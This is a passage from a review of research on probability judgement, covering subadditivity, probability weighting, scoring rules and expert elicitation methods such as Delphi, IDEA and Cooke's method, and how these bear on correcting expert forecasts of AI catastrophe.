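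Fox, Rogers and Tversky (1996), in *Options Traders Exhibit Subadditive Decision Weights*, asked professional options traders, who price uncertainty for a living, to price two kinds of gamble. When the traders knew the chances, their prices matched the expected value, so they would price a 50% chance of $100 at $50. When the payoff depended on future stock prices, they had to judge the chances themselves, and their prices no longer followed the standard theory. Fox and colleagues attribute this to subadditivity in the traders' judged probabilities, which their skill with known probabilities did not prevent.

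It is hard to say how much expertise reduces subadditivity. The physicians' probabilities for the four outcomes added up to 164%, a large excess for people who treat such patients, but Redelmeier and colleagues did not ask laypeople about the same outcomes, and laypeople might have done even worse. It is also unclear which kind of knowledge matters for AI risk. An AI researcher may know a great deal about how systems are trained and very little about how a catastrophe would unfold. Fox and Clemen's result gives some reason to expect less distortion on questions about training than on questions about extinction.

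### A replication with 603 people

Several of the early experiments were small. In *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman (2025) used 603 American participants recruited online to repeat four experiments that Fox and Rottenstreich published in 2003. The experiments changed the wording of a question without listing any categories. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week suggests two possibilities, that it will or it won't, while asking whether the hottest day of the week will be Sunday suggests seven, one for each day.

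The last column of the table gives the strength of pull, λ, that would produce the difference between the two means under the equal-shares formula. A λ of zero means no pull, and a λ of one means that people ignore their evidence and split the probability equally.

| Event | Mean, two-way wording (equal share) | Mean, many-way wording (equal share) | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunday is the hottest day of the week | 31.9% (50%) | 26.7% (14%) | 0.15 |
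| Michigan wins a seven-team lacrosse scoring title | 27.7% (50%) | 25.1% (14%) | 0.08 |
| IBM's share price rises most of 30 stocks | 19.8% (50%) | 18.0% (3%) | 0.04 |
| The warmest day falls on a weekday | 56.8% (50%) | 66.9% (71%) | 0.47 |
| An applicant gets one of 10 jobs for 100 applicants | 59.9% (50%) | 47.5% (10%) | 0.31 |

All five differences were in the predicted direction, but the differences in means for lacrosse and IBM were small enough to be due to chance. The effects were generally weaker than in 2003. On the weekday question, for example, the gap was 0.87 standard deviations in the original experiment, which had 42 participants, and 0.48 in the replication.

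The same people answered all five questions, yet the implied pull ranges from 0.04 to 0.47. An analyst who estimated λ from the weekday question and applied it to the IBM question would subtract far too much. This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to correct forecasts of AI catastrophe using a pull measured on ordinary questions. Estimating the pull by varying the categories in the catastrophe question itself would be safer.

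The answers about IBM were also far too high under either wording. Someone who knew nothing about the 30 companies should say about 3%, but the means were 18% and 20%, and even the medians were 5% and 10%. So the number of categories that the wording suggests explains very little of the error.

In the fourth experiment, people chose between a sure $10 and a bet that paid $50 if one company's stock rose the most. Fox and Rottenstreich found that 23% took the bet under the two-way wording and 11% under the many-way wording. In the replication, Ding and Feldman found 21% and 24%, a difference in the opposite direction and well within chance. They did not pay participants according to their choices, whereas Fox and Rottenstreich had paid some of theirs. This result fits poorly with the head-scan experiment, in which wording did affect decisions, although the longer wording in that experiment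 named dangerous illnesses.

### Results in the other direction

Naming atypical examples of a category can lower its judged probability, as Sloman and colleagues reported in 2004. For instance, a description of death from disease might name pneumonia, diabetes and cirrhosis before adding "or any other disease", so that people think less about heart disease and cancer. In earlier experiments, Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski varied how representative the named example was and did not find the effect support theory predicts. They suggest that people understand a category narrowly, in terms of its typical members.

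These results are consistent with the trial experiment if unpacking can have different effects in different cases. Most people would think of an acquittal first as an alternative to a guilty verdict, but cirrhosis is not the first disease they would think of as a cause of death.

The probabilities people give for an event and its opposite do not always sum to 100%. Macchi, Osherson and Krantz asked some people for the probability that alcohol has a lower freezing point than gasoline, and others for the probability that gasoline has the lower freezing point. The two groups' average answers summed to less than 100%. Few people know much that supports either claim, so they may have given a low probability to whichever one they read.

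Another cause is confusion about conditional probabilities. Suppose a warning sign appears in 30% of dangerous systems and 10% of safe ones. Someone who sees the sign and mistakes these figures for the probabilities that the system is dangerous or safe would give answers of 30% and 10%, which sum to only 40%. Villejoubert and Mandel found that this confusion predicted when people's answers would sum to less or more than 100%. *Instruction in information structuring improves Bayesian judgment in intelligence analysts* calculates that the sums in their study averaged 91.6%. That paper calls sums below 100% subadditive, the reverse of the usage in support theory.

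Some combinations of people's answers do obey probability theory on average, as Costello and Watts found with questions about Irish weather. This is evidence against the view that people are generally unable to reason about probability, but it does not help an analyst who needs the probability of a single event.

### Judged frequencies of rare events

Most of these experiments compare people's answers with each other, but *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978) compared them with death statistics. People overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones. They also consistently gave higher estimates for some causes than for others that kill about as many people.

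The first finding may partly reflect regression to the mean, so it is weaker evidence than it seems that experts overestimate the risk of a rare catastrophe. Random errors push the average answer up for the rarest causes and down for the most common ones, as in Erev, Wallsten and Budescu's account of stated probabilities. On that account, the direction of the apparent bias depends on how the researcher groups the data.

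Suppose the typical cause of death kills 1,000 people a year, and judged and actual numbers of deaths are equally spread out on a logarithmic scale, with a correlation of 0.8. Causes that kill 10 people a year will then be judged, on average, to kill about 25, and causes judged to kill 10 will kill about 25 on average. A researcher who groups causes by the actual number of deaths will therefore find that people overestimate the rare ones, while one who groups them by people's answers will find that the low answers are too low.

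An analyst who corrects forecasts of AI risk has only the answers, so the second grouping applies. Therefore, lowering every small probability because people overestimate rare causes of death could make the forecasts worse. The case for lowering a probability is stronger when it is an average of many people's answers.

Regression does not explain why people consistently exaggerate particular causes of death. They probably do so because some deaths, such as homicides, get far more publicity than others and come to mind more easily. Zhu and colleagues describe an experiment in which ease of recall led participants to estimate that four pages of a novel would contain more seven-letter words ending in "ing" than seven-letter words with "n" in sixth place, even though every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" in sixth place. AI catastrophes also get plenty of publicity, but there are no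 death statistics to check the estimates against, so nobody can measure how much publicity has raised them.

### Which answer is wrong

When the parts of an event get more probability than the whole, scaling the parts down can make them less accurate. In the case of causes of death, people gave natural causes 58% as a whole and a total of 73% when the category was split into parts. Roughly nine in ten deaths in the United States are from natural causes, so both numbers were too low, but the total for the parts was closer to the truth.

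Scaling down would have helped for the heart-attack patient. Redelmeier and colleagues compared the physicians' averages with published frequencies and found that all four were too high. The answers in both experiments were subadditive, but one set needed to be raised and the other lowered, and it took outside statistics to tell which was which.

Coherent answers can be further from the truth than incoherent ones. The medical students' probabilities of survival and death summed to almost exactly 100%, but their estimate of 21% for death in hospital was further above the published frequency than the physicians' 14%.

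The 164% also describes the physicians as a group, since each gave only one number. Some may have been accurate, and dividing every answer by 1.64 would make theirs too low. Published frequencies could help an analyst identify the accurate physicians, but no such frequencies exist for AI catastrophes.

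## Experiments with bets: probability weighting and when it affects a stated probability

A well-known finding in psychology and economics is that people overweight small probabilities when choosing between gambles. The finding concerns decision weights, which measure how much an outcome's probability influences a choice. A decision weight can differ from the probability the person believes, so the finding doesn't by itself show that experts' low forecasts of AI catastrophe are still too high.

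The weight people give a probability when choosing between bets is easy to confuse with the probability they state. The Forecasting Research Institute and Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, write that people usually ignore tiny probabilities but overweight them when asked to think about them. They cite Kahneman and Tversky (1979), *Prospect theory*, a paper about choice, for the instability of tiny probability estimates. The claim may be true of forecasts too, but experiments on gambles don't establish that.

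### Measuring decision weights

*Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) measured the decision weights of 25 graduate students. Each student chose between a gamble, such as a 5% chance of $100, and each of seven sure amounts of money. A second set of seven amounts then narrowed down the gamble's cash equivalent, the sum at which the student switched from the gamble to the sure money.

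The median cash equivalent was $14 for a 5% chance of $100, $36 for a 50% chance and $78 for a 95% chance. The screen showed each gamble's probabilities and expected value, so mistaken beliefs about the chances cannot explain why these amounts differ from $5, $50 and $95.

Tversky and Kahneman described the results with a probability weighting function, a curve that turns probabilities into decision weights:

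w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, every weight equals its probability. If γ is below 1, small probabilities get too much weight, and moderate and large ones get too little. The median γ was 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses. For a 1% chance of a gain, 0.01^0.61 is 0.060 and 0.99^0.61 is 0.994. Their sum, 1.054, raised to the power 1/0.61 is 1.090, and dividing 0.060 by 1.090 gives a weight of about 5.5%. The same calculation gives a 50% chance a weight of about 42%.

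Cash equivalents also depend on how much people value additional money. Tversky and Kahneman estimated that the value of a gain is proportional to its amount raised to the power 0.88, so $100 is worth less than ten times as much as $10. Someone with their median parameters would give a 5% chance a weight of 13.2% but would price a 5% chance of $100 at about $10 rather than $13.20. An analyst who wants to infer a belief from a price therefore has to correct for both probability weighting and the declining value of additional money.

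### Small probabilities and differences between people

Prelec proposed another weighting function in 1998, w(p) = exp(−(−ln p)^α). With α = 0.65, it gives nearly the same weights as Tversky and Kahneman's function for probabilities of 5% and 10%, but the weights differ more for very small probabilities.

| Probability | Tversky and Kahneman's function, γ = 0.61 | Prelec's function, α = 0.65 |
|---|---|---|
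| 50% | 42.1% | 45.5% |
| 10% | 18.6% | 17.9% |
| 5% | 13.2% | 13.0% |
| 1% | 5.5% | 6.7% |
| 0.1% | 1.4% | 3.0% |
| 0.0001% | 0.02% | 0.40% |

The two functions differ even more when an analyst converts a decision weight back into a probability. A weight of 1% corresponds to a probability of about 0.05% under the first function and about 0.003% under the second.

Tversky and Kahneman claim a reasonably good fit for their weighting function only between 5% and 95%. They warn that people may either greatly overweight very small probabilities or ignore them. In their data, the weights are unstable at 1%. The median cash equivalent for a 1% chance of $200 was $10, or 5% of the prize, but for a 1% chance of $400 it was $12, or 3%. Many forecasts of AI catastrophe are at or below 1%, where the experiments give the least guidance.

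The curve also varies between people, so the median γ might be badly wrong for any particular expert. For gambles with at most a 10% chance of a gain, most of the students usually set a cash equivalent above the expected value, and 14 of the 25 always did, excluding choices where the two were equal. One student did so only 16% of the time. Individual answers were also noisy. When students priced the same gamble in two sessions, the correlation between their prices averaged 0.55.

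### Rare events learned from experience

The students read the probabilities on a screen. In 2004, Hertwig, Barron, Weber and Erev instead let people learn about gambles by drawing outcomes from them as often as they liked. These participants tended to choose as if they gave rare outcomes too little weight.

Small samples explain part of this. Someone who draws 15 times from a gamble has a 21% chance of never seeing an outcome with a probability of 10%, and an 86% chance of never seeing one with a probability of 1%. Fox and Hadar argued in 2006 that such sampling error could explain the result, because prospect theory fitted people's choices once the analysis used the probabilities people judged from their samples. In 2009, Ungemach, Chater and Stewart made sure every participant saw each outcome in proportion to its true probability. The difference between described and experienced gambles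 shrank but did not disappear.

Experts know of AI catastrophe only from descriptions and arguments, which might lead them to overweight its probability when they make decisions. But they have years of experience with AI systems that caused no catastrophe, which might lead them to underweight it. So an expert's bets may not exaggerate the risk.

### Uncertainty about one's own answer

Enke and Graeber (2023), in *Cognitive Uncertainty*, offer an explanation that applies to both bets and stated probabilities. People who are unsure of their answer to a hard problem may settle on something near the middle, so their answers change too little when the probabilities change.

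In one experiment, 500 people priced gambles and then said how certain they were that their true valuation was within 50 cents of that price. Another 500 estimated the probability that a computer had drawn coloured balls from one of two bags rather than the other, and said how certain they were that the best possible estimate was within one percentage point of theirs. All 1,000 also estimated the chance that an investment in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, would be worth less than a given amount in a year.

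In all three tasks, the answers of people who were less sure of them responded less to differences in probability. When the probability of winning rose by 10 points, the price of a gamble rose by about 7.3% of the prize among people who reported no uncertainty and by about 4% among those who reported 50% uncertainty. In the task with the bags, the corresponding increases in stated probability were 7.1 and 5 points.

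The stock-market results are harder to interpret because Enke and Graeber compared the answers with historical frequencies, and someone with good reason to expect an unusual year should give a probability that differs from them.

To test whether difficulty causes the flattening, Enke and Graeber wrote some of the probabilities as arithmetic problems, such as (7 × 6/2 − 11)% for 10%. This raised participants' average uncertainty by 45% for gambles and 48% for the bags, and flattened the answers in both tasks. A weighting function with a fixed γ cannot explain why the same 10% chance has a different effect when it is written as a calculation.

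The amount of flattening depends on the task and the person, so these results don't justify applying the inverse of the weighting function to stated probabilities, even though both kinds of answer are too flat. On the log-odds scale, the slope for the bags was 0.55 among people who reported no uncertainty and 0.34 among those who reported 50% uncertainty. Ignoring a small constant, an average answer of 20% would correspond to about 7% in the first group and 2% in the second. Nobody knows which slope, if either, suits AI researchers judging the probability of extinction.

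A survey on AI risk could ask respondents how sure they are that their answer is the best one given what they know. This would help an analyst identify the answers most likely to be too close to the middle of the scale, but it would not show how much to correct them.

Where the middle lies is also uncertain. Enke and Graeber estimate it at close to 50% for the task with the bags. They then tested the equal-shares account, which predicts that people drift toward an equal probability for each outcome, by raising the number of possible outcomes from two to ten. The results were mixed.

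### Judging first and weighting second

*A Belief-Based Account of Decision Under Uncertainty* (Fox and Tversky, 1998) proposes a two-stage model that separates errors of belief from the weighting of probabilities in choice. A person first judges the probability of an event, as support theory describes, and then weights that probability when choosing, as prospect theory describes. The decision weight of event A is w(P(A)), where P(A) is the judged probability of A and w is the weighting function.

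Fox and Tversky tested the two-stage model with bets on the 1995 professional basketball playoffs and on economic indicators in a simulated economy. Participants priced the bets and judged the probabilities of the events. Under the classical theory of choice, a risk-averse person's prices for bets on the separate parts of an event cannot add up to more than their price for a bet on the whole. Participants' prices violated this rule, as the two-stage model predicts when people overestimate the probabilities of the parts.

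Fox, Rogers and Tversky found that options traders priced bets with known chances correctly, so their second stage showed no distortion. Their first-stage judgements were subadditive, meaning that the probabilities they gave to the parts of an event added up to more than the probability they gave to the whole. Applying the inverse of a typical weighting function to their bets would have adjusted for a second-stage distortion that they did not have.

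Suppose an expert's evidence supports a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe, but a vivid list of scenarios leads them to judge the chance to be 2%. With γ = 0.61, the judged 2% has a decision weight of 8.1%. An analyst who has correctly inferred this weight from the expert's choices can recover the judged 2% by applying the inverse of w. Reducing the 2% to 1% requires a separate correction for the effect of the list.

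If the expert states 2% in a survey, the second stage has not happened. Applying the inverse of w to that 2% would give 0.17%, about a sixth of what the evidence supports. The same mistake would turn a survey median of 5% into about 0.8%. Stated probabilities may well need correcting, but the size of the correction has to come from evidence about stated probabilities.

### Inferring a probability from a bet

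The inverse of w is appropriate when an analyst infers a probability from the price of a bet or from choices between lotteries. Suppose a bet pays $100 if an AI system passes some test, and a person with Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters values it at $10. The price is 10% of the prize, and raising 0.10 to the power 0.88 gives a decision weight of 13.2%. The inverse of w converts that weight to a probability of 5%. The answer depends on the person's parameters, so the analyst should first measure that person's prices for gambles with known chances.

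Another method avoids estimating the curve. The analyst asks whether the person would rather bet on winning $100 if the AI system passes the test or $100 if they draw a red ball from a box, then varies the share of red balls until the person has no preference. If this happens when 5% of the balls are red, the inferred probability that the system passes is 5%. The prizes are equal and any weighting affects both bets in the same way, so both cancel out.

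Heath and Tversky (1991) trace this method to Frank Ramsey and describe an objection by Daniel Ellsberg. Many people would rather bet on a box with 50 red and 50 green balls than on one whose mixture they don't know, whichever colour wins. Red and green cannot both be less than 50% likely in the second box, so these choices reflect a dislike of unknown chances as well as people's beliefs. But Tversky and Kahneman note that people often prefer betting on a subject they know well to betting on a game of chance they think they are equally likely to win. An AI expert's bets on AI could therefore imply probabilities higher than the expert believes.

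Nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct, so methods that use bets can at most recover experts' beliefs about earlier or smaller events.

### Correcting paid reports

Researchers often pay people for accurate probabilities. Under the quadratic scoring rule, a person who reports probability r for an event receives a share of a prize equal to 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it does not. In both cases, the share is 1 minus the Brier score. People maximize their expected payment by reporting the probability they believe, but someone who weights probabilities or dislikes risk may prefer to report a probability closer to 50%.

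In Tversky and Kahneman's theory, someone with γ = 0.61 who values money in proportion to its amount and believes that an event has a probability of 1% would report 8.8%. They receive the better payment if the event does not happen, and they give that payment the weight of a 99% chance, which is 91.2%. That leaves 8.8% for the event. Applying the inverse of w directly to the 8.8% report would give 2.3%, still more than twice the belief, because the report depends on the weight of the event *not* happening. For any belief between about 36% and 64%, the same person would report exactly 50%.

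Offerman, Sonnemans and colleagues (2009), in *A Truth Serum for Non-Bayesians*, show how to correct such reports without assuming a particular weighting function. Sonnemans and Offerman (2001), in *Is the Quadratic Scoring Rule really incentive compatible?*, had earlier proposed a way to correct for risk attitudes and probability weighting. The 2009 method works as follows:

1. Pay the person under the scoring rule for reports on events with known probabilities, such as rolls of dice.
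2. Draw the curve that relates this person's reports to the known probabilities.
3. Under the same rule, collect reports on the events of interest. In the experiment by Offerman and colleagues, these were statements such as that snow fell in Amsterdam in March 1861.
4. For each report, find the known probability at which the person gave the same answer. This is the corrected probability.

For example, suppose someone reports 12% for an event with a known chance of 5%, and 20% for one with a known chance of 10%. If they report 16% for snow in Amsterdam, linear interpolation gives a corrected probability of 7.5%.

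The method requires asking each person many extra questions, and it cannot recover a belief where the curve is flat. A person who reports 50% for every known chance from 36% to 64% could hold any belief in that range when they report 50% for snow. The method also assumes that people report on dice and on uncertain events in the same way. Enke and Graeber's results cast some doubt on this, since the curve may be flatter for uncertain events, which are harder to judge. At best, the method recovers what the person believes, including any error.

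Very small probabilities are a particular problem because the quadratic rule hardly penalizes errors near zero. A false report lowers the expected payment by the prize times the squared difference between the report and the belief. Someone who believes 0.1% but reports 1% therefore loses less than one cent of a $100 prize. A careless respondent has almost no financial reason to distinguish the two, and an analyst trying to invert the curve would find mostly noise.

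### Paying with a chance to win

Hossain and Okui (2013), in *The Binarized Scoring Rule*, tried to solve the problem of risk attitudes by paying people with a chance of winning a fixed prize, where the chance depends on their report. In a common version, a person who reports probability r wins with probability 1 − (1 − r)² if the event happens and 1 − r² if it does not. Anyone who wants the best overall chance of winning should report their belief, whether or not they dislike risk.

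Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2022), in *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility*, tested whether people do so. They told students the probability that a computer would choose a red urn over a blue one, asked them to report that probability, and offered an $8 prize under the binarized rule. All the students read that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning. Students in one group also saw how each possible report would affect their chances.

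In the group that saw these details, 41.5% of the reports differed from the probability the students had just read, compared with 21.7% in the group that didn't see them. When the known probability wasn't 50%, the details raised the share of reports that moved toward the middle, from 5.8% to 28.3%. The students understood the question well enough when they couldn't see the payments, so displaying the payments must have caused much of the distortion.

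The numbers on the screen may explain this. A student who knows that the chance of red is 80% and reports 80% has a 96% chance of winning if the urn is red and 36% if it is blue. Reporting 70% changes these chances to 91% and 51%. This lowers the overall chance of winning from 84% to 83%, because red is four times as likely as blue, but gaining 15 percentage points for a loss of five looks attractive. One student explained that they mostly stayed near 50% because it gave them a 75% chance of winning whichever urn the computer chose.

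Another group had a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning for each report. For known probabilities other than 50%, 39.8% of this group's reports were false, compared with 52.8% in the group that had the details but no calculator. The calculator group's errors no longer leaned toward 50%. A simpler remedy is to tell people that honest reporting pays best and give them the formula only if they ask for it. One of the 60 students who took part on those terms asked for the formula.

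The distortion can change a study's conclusions. Danz and colleagues repeated an experiment on gender and competition in which men had been more overconfident than women. They found the same gap when they hid the payment details, but not when they showed them. Showing the payment details to AI experts and superforecasters could similarly shrink a real difference between the two groups.

*Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"* confirms the pull toward the middle, but it reanalyses the original data and so adds no independent evidence. Whether paying for accuracy is worthwhile remains unsettled. Danz and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which paid methods outperformed unpaid questions. *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?* describes a later online comparison by Banko-Ferran, Burdea and Woon, in which complex payment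 rules, despite their theoretical advantages, did not always produce better data than simply asking.

An analyst who already has reports under a binarized rule could correct them with the method of Offerman and colleagues, using known probabilities and the same display of payments. Fitting a separate curve for each person would be important. Even with the details on screen, 47% of the reports on known probabilities other than 50% were exactly right, and a single curve fitted to the whole group would have made them wrong.

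## Elicitation protocols and how well they reduce distortion

Offerman and colleagues' method corrects a probability after someone has reported it. An elicitation protocol applies earlier and sets who answers, what they read beforehand and whether they can revise their answers after hearing others' reasons. The main protocols address overconfidence, group pressure and differences in skill between experts. They do little about subadditivity or the pull toward equal shares, which depend on the wording of each question, so a panel that follows a protocol can still give distorted answers.

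### Delphi

Researchers at RAND, an American research institute, developed the Delphi method in the 1950s. Lorenz and Fritz (2026), in *Scalable Delphi*, describe the usual procedure:

1. Each expert reads the same briefing and privately gives an estimate with written reasons.
2. A facilitator circulates an anonymous summary of the estimates, the main disagreements and the reasons for unusual answers.
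3. The experts revise their estimates privately.
4. The facilitator repeats the second and third steps until the answers settle, then combines them.

Anonymity is meant to stop experts from deferring to a senior or forceful colleague. Written reasons help experts notice when they have misread the question.

Rowe and Wright reviewed the experiments on Delphi panels in 1999. In 12 studies, the panels were more accurate than a simple average of estimates from people who had not interacted. They were less accurate in two studies and tied in two. Against ordinary discussion groups, they were more accurate in five studies, less accurate in one and tied in two. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperformed other structured procedures.

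Discussion rounds reduce disagreement whether or not the panel is right. If the evidence supports 1% and experts' first answers range from 1% to 9%, discussion might bring them all to 4%. An analyst who took the narrower spread as a sign of accuracy would be misled. The process is also slow. Lorenz and Fritz estimate that a typical three-round study takes three to four months, and an American assessment of accident risks at five nuclear plants involved several hundred experts and took several years.

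### The Sheffield framework

In Jeremy Oakley and Anthony O'Hagan's Sheffield elicitation framework, experts meet and agree on one probability distribution. Each expert first writes down the lowest and highest plausible values of a quantity, then the median (the value that the true value is equally likely to be above or below), and then the quartiles. A facilitator fits a curve to each expert's answers and shows the curves to the group.

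After discussing their differences, the experts choose the distribution an impartial observer would hold after hearing the discussion. The facilitator then reads back what the distribution implies, such as a one-in-ten chance that the quantity exceeds 40, and the group adjusts it if that seems wrong.

Asking experts for the limits first is meant to reduce anchoring, the tendency to start from a best guess and adjust too little. Reading the implications of their numbers back to them catches numbers that don't match what they believe. But a confident expert can still dominate the discussion, and no large study has tested this approach against known answers, as studies have for Delphi and Cooke's method.

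The framework suits quantities such as the share of phishing emails that succeed. An expert's belief about a one-off event such as extinction is a single probability, so it has no median or quartiles to elicit.

### IDEA and its four-step question

*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), in which experts estimate alone, discuss their answers together, and then revise their estimates alone. The analyst combines only the revised estimates, so the experts don't have to agree.

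For each quantity, experts give the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the truth lies between the two limits. This format is meant to reduce overconfidence, because people usually give a range that is far too narrow when asked for one with an 80% chance of containing the truth.

In 2010, Speirs-Bridge and colleagues tested the four-step question in three studies of health experts and ecologists. Ranges that should have contained the truth 80% of the time did so 68.1% of the time. In the two studies that compared formats, the four-step question reduced overconfidence by 0.61 standard deviations compared with asking for a range at a set confidence level. The confidence interval ran from 0.04 to 1.18, so the true benefit could be tiny.

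Because experts choose their own confidence levels, the analyst has to rescale their ranges before comparing them. Suppose an expert's best guess is 1%, with a range of 0.5% to 3% and 50% confidence. To get a 90% range, the usual method multiplies each limit's distance from the best guess by 1.8 (90/50), which gives 0.1% to 4.6%. If the expert had been 40% confident in the same range, the lower limit would be below zero. Stretching the range on the log-odds scale avoids this.

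Hemming and colleagues (2018) tested the whole protocol by having 76 people in eight groups predict 14 outcomes on the Great Barrier Reef. The pooled group answers were almost always better than individuals' answers, and discussion improved both. The outcomes were ordinary measurable quantities, so the test provides little evidence about how well the protocol works for probabilities below 1%.

### Cooke's method

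Cooke's method addresses differences in skill among experts. Experts answer the questions of interest along with seed questions, whose answers the organizers already know or will soon learn. For each quantity, an expert estimates a 5th, 50th and 95th percentile.

With 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should have about one true answer below the lowest value, nine in each of the two middle intervals and one above the highest value. If *s* is the observed share in each interval and *p* the expected share, the mismatch is:

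I = Σ s × ln(s/p)

The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would have a mismatch at least this large by chance. The analyst finds it by comparing 2 × 20 × I with a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. An expert with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores about 0.62, while one with counts of 4, 6, 6 and 4 scores about 0.006.

Each expert's weight is their calibration score multiplied by a measure of informativeness, which is higher for narrower ranges. If the two experts are equally informative, the first gets about 100 times the weight of the second. Experts whose calibration score falls below a cutoff get no weight.

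Colson and Cooke (2017) compared performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies. When they tested the weights on the same seed questions used to set them, performance weights did better in 32 studies. When they set the weights on 80% of the seed questions and tested them on the rest, performance weights did better in 26 studies on a score that combines calibration and informativeness. Equal weights were better calibrated on the held-out questions, so the advantage of performance weights came from their narrower ranges.

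Weighting can also leave the answer almost unchanged. Lorenz and Fritz discuss a 2019 study in which 22 experts estimated how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. For 2050 under high warming, the performance-weighted median was close to the equally weighted one, about 120 mm.

For AI risk, seed questions could cover next year's benchmark scores or the number of reported cyberattacks. But the experts who do well on these questions may not be the best judges of extinction risk. And if all the experts share an error in judging that risk, no weighting of their answers will remove it.

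### Ranges, scales and reference events

An elicitor can give experts ranges for an uncertain quantity and ask how probable each is, or give them probabilities and ask for the corresponding values. Winman, Hansson and Juslin (2004) compared similar tasks and found that people who produced their own ranges were badly overconfident. This overconfidence almost disappeared when people instead judged the probability that a given range contained the answer. However, listing fixed ranges can pull experts toward giving each range the same probability.

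The response scale matters most for small probabilities. In 2000 Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor asked forensic psychologists and psychiatrists how likely a patient was to harm someone after leaving hospital. The clinicians gave lower answers when the scale offered more small probabilities to choose from. Neither teaching them how to make such judgements nor asking for frequencies instead of probabilities removed the effect.

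Asking for "1 in X" also lets people express very small probabilities, but Woloshin, Schwartz and colleagues found in 2000 that people had great difficulty with it. People had more success with a percentage scale that magnified the part below 1%. Analysts can make mistakes with "1 in X" answers too. If two experts say 1 in 10 and 1 in 1,000, their mean probability is about 5%, but averaging the two values of X gives 1 in 505, or 0.2%.

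Interviewers can also ask experts to compare the event with one whose probability is easy to work out. For example, is an AI catastrophe more or less likely than seven heads in a row from a fair coin (0.8%)? If the expert says it is less likely, the interviewer asks about ten heads (0.1%). Each extra head halves the probability, so four well-chosen comparisons can place an answer between 50% and 0.003% to within a factor of two. The first comparison may act as an anchor, so interviewers should vary it at random.

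Finally, a survey can ask for the probabilities of the whole event, its parts and its complement, so that the analyst can check whether the answers are coherent. If the same person answers every question, the analyst can repair that person's answers, but the person may have adjusted later answers to fit earlier ones. Putting the questions to separate random groups avoids this problem but reveals only the average inconsistency. A large survey can use both designs.

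### Paying forecasters to predict another panel

Paying forecasters for accuracy requires a known outcome, and a forecast about 2100 will not have one for decades. Karger, Monrad, Mellers and Tetlock proposed reciprocal scoring in 2021 as a substitute. Organizers recruit two panels of skilled forecasters and pay each person according to how close their forecast is to the other panel's median. If the panels cannot communicate and each expects the other to be careful, forecasters can best predict the other panel's median by making a careful estimate of their own.

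Karger and colleagues tested reciprocal scoring by randomly assigning forecasters to different incentives on questions that resolved. Forecasters under reciprocal scoring were about as accurate as those with ordinary incentives for accuracy. The organizers of the 2022 tournament on existential risk later used reciprocal scoring for their long-range questions.

The main objection is that the method can reward a shared error. Suppose a forecaster has good reasons to believe the probability is 1% but expects the other panel to say 5%, because that figure is well known from surveys. The forecaster then expects a higher reward for reporting 5% than for reporting 1%. If everyone reasons this way, both panels will say 5%, and their agreement will look like evidence that 5% is correct.

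The randomized test does not resolve this objection. On short-range questions, news and past frequencies probably keep a skilled panel's median near the truth, so predicting that median is nearly the same task as predicting the event. But the other panel's median on extinction could be far from the truth.

### Nine experts on ransomware

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), Murray, Quarks and colleagues used the IDEA protocol to estimate how AI would change the harm from ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized firms. Their model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds and the damage from each success. They approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part.

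Experts had to imagine that a particular hacking task was the hardest an AI system could solve, then estimate each quantity for attackers with access to that system. With ten quantities and five levels of capability, each of the two rounds required 50 judgements of four numbers each. To reduce the work, the researchers skipped any probability that was already at least 85% without AI. They also provided calibration exercises and had superforecasters lead the discussion. With only one panel, nobody can tell which of these measures helped.

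Some answers looked inconsistent. One expert's estimate was only a third of the baseline for attackers without AI, and Murray and colleagues suspect that the expert ignored the baseline. Another expert gave the same estimate for every level of AI capability. The first answer could still be right. When the researchers used language models as simulated experts, the models generated arguments that current AI tools might mislead attackers and slow them down, though these were about other kinds of attack. Asking the expert whether they meant that AI would reduce the risk would settle this, whereas automatically raising the answer to the baseline might discard a real opinion.

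Murray and colleagues also checked whether experts who were far from the group average gave wider ranges, as they might if they took the others' views seriously. The correlation between distance and width averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.80 across experts. These correlations don't show which experts were overconfident, because the group average may have been wrong.

The format of an elicitation can make experts' answers more consistent. The human panel's answers implied that total risk rises steadily with AI capability, while the simulated experts' answers sometimes implied that it falls. But the humans saw all five tasks together, which may have prompted them to put their answers in increasing order. Showing the tasks separately to some experts would test this.

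Other distortions arise when the model turns experts' answers into a total. Experts tend to report the most likely value, but expected damage depends on the mean. The model uses a distribution with mean (a + 4m + b)/6, where a is the lowest possible value, m the most likely and b the highest. If a is $100,000, m is $500,000 and b is $10 million, the mean is about $2 million, four times the most likely value. Setting b too low would therefore reduce the estimated risk substantially. Murray and colleagues advise modelling extreme damage separately and recommend against using their exact figures for decisions.

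The method also gives no probability to routes the model leaves out, a simplification that Murray and colleagues acknowledge. Better estimates of the listed steps would not correct these omissions.

### A Delphi study of 272 experts

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study, run in three rounds from September to November 2025. For each of 24 risks within their expertise, experts spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic (for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses). The mean probability of catastrophic harm was 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 12.8% for false information. Even assuming practical efforts to reduce the risks, the mean probability was at least 5% for all 24.

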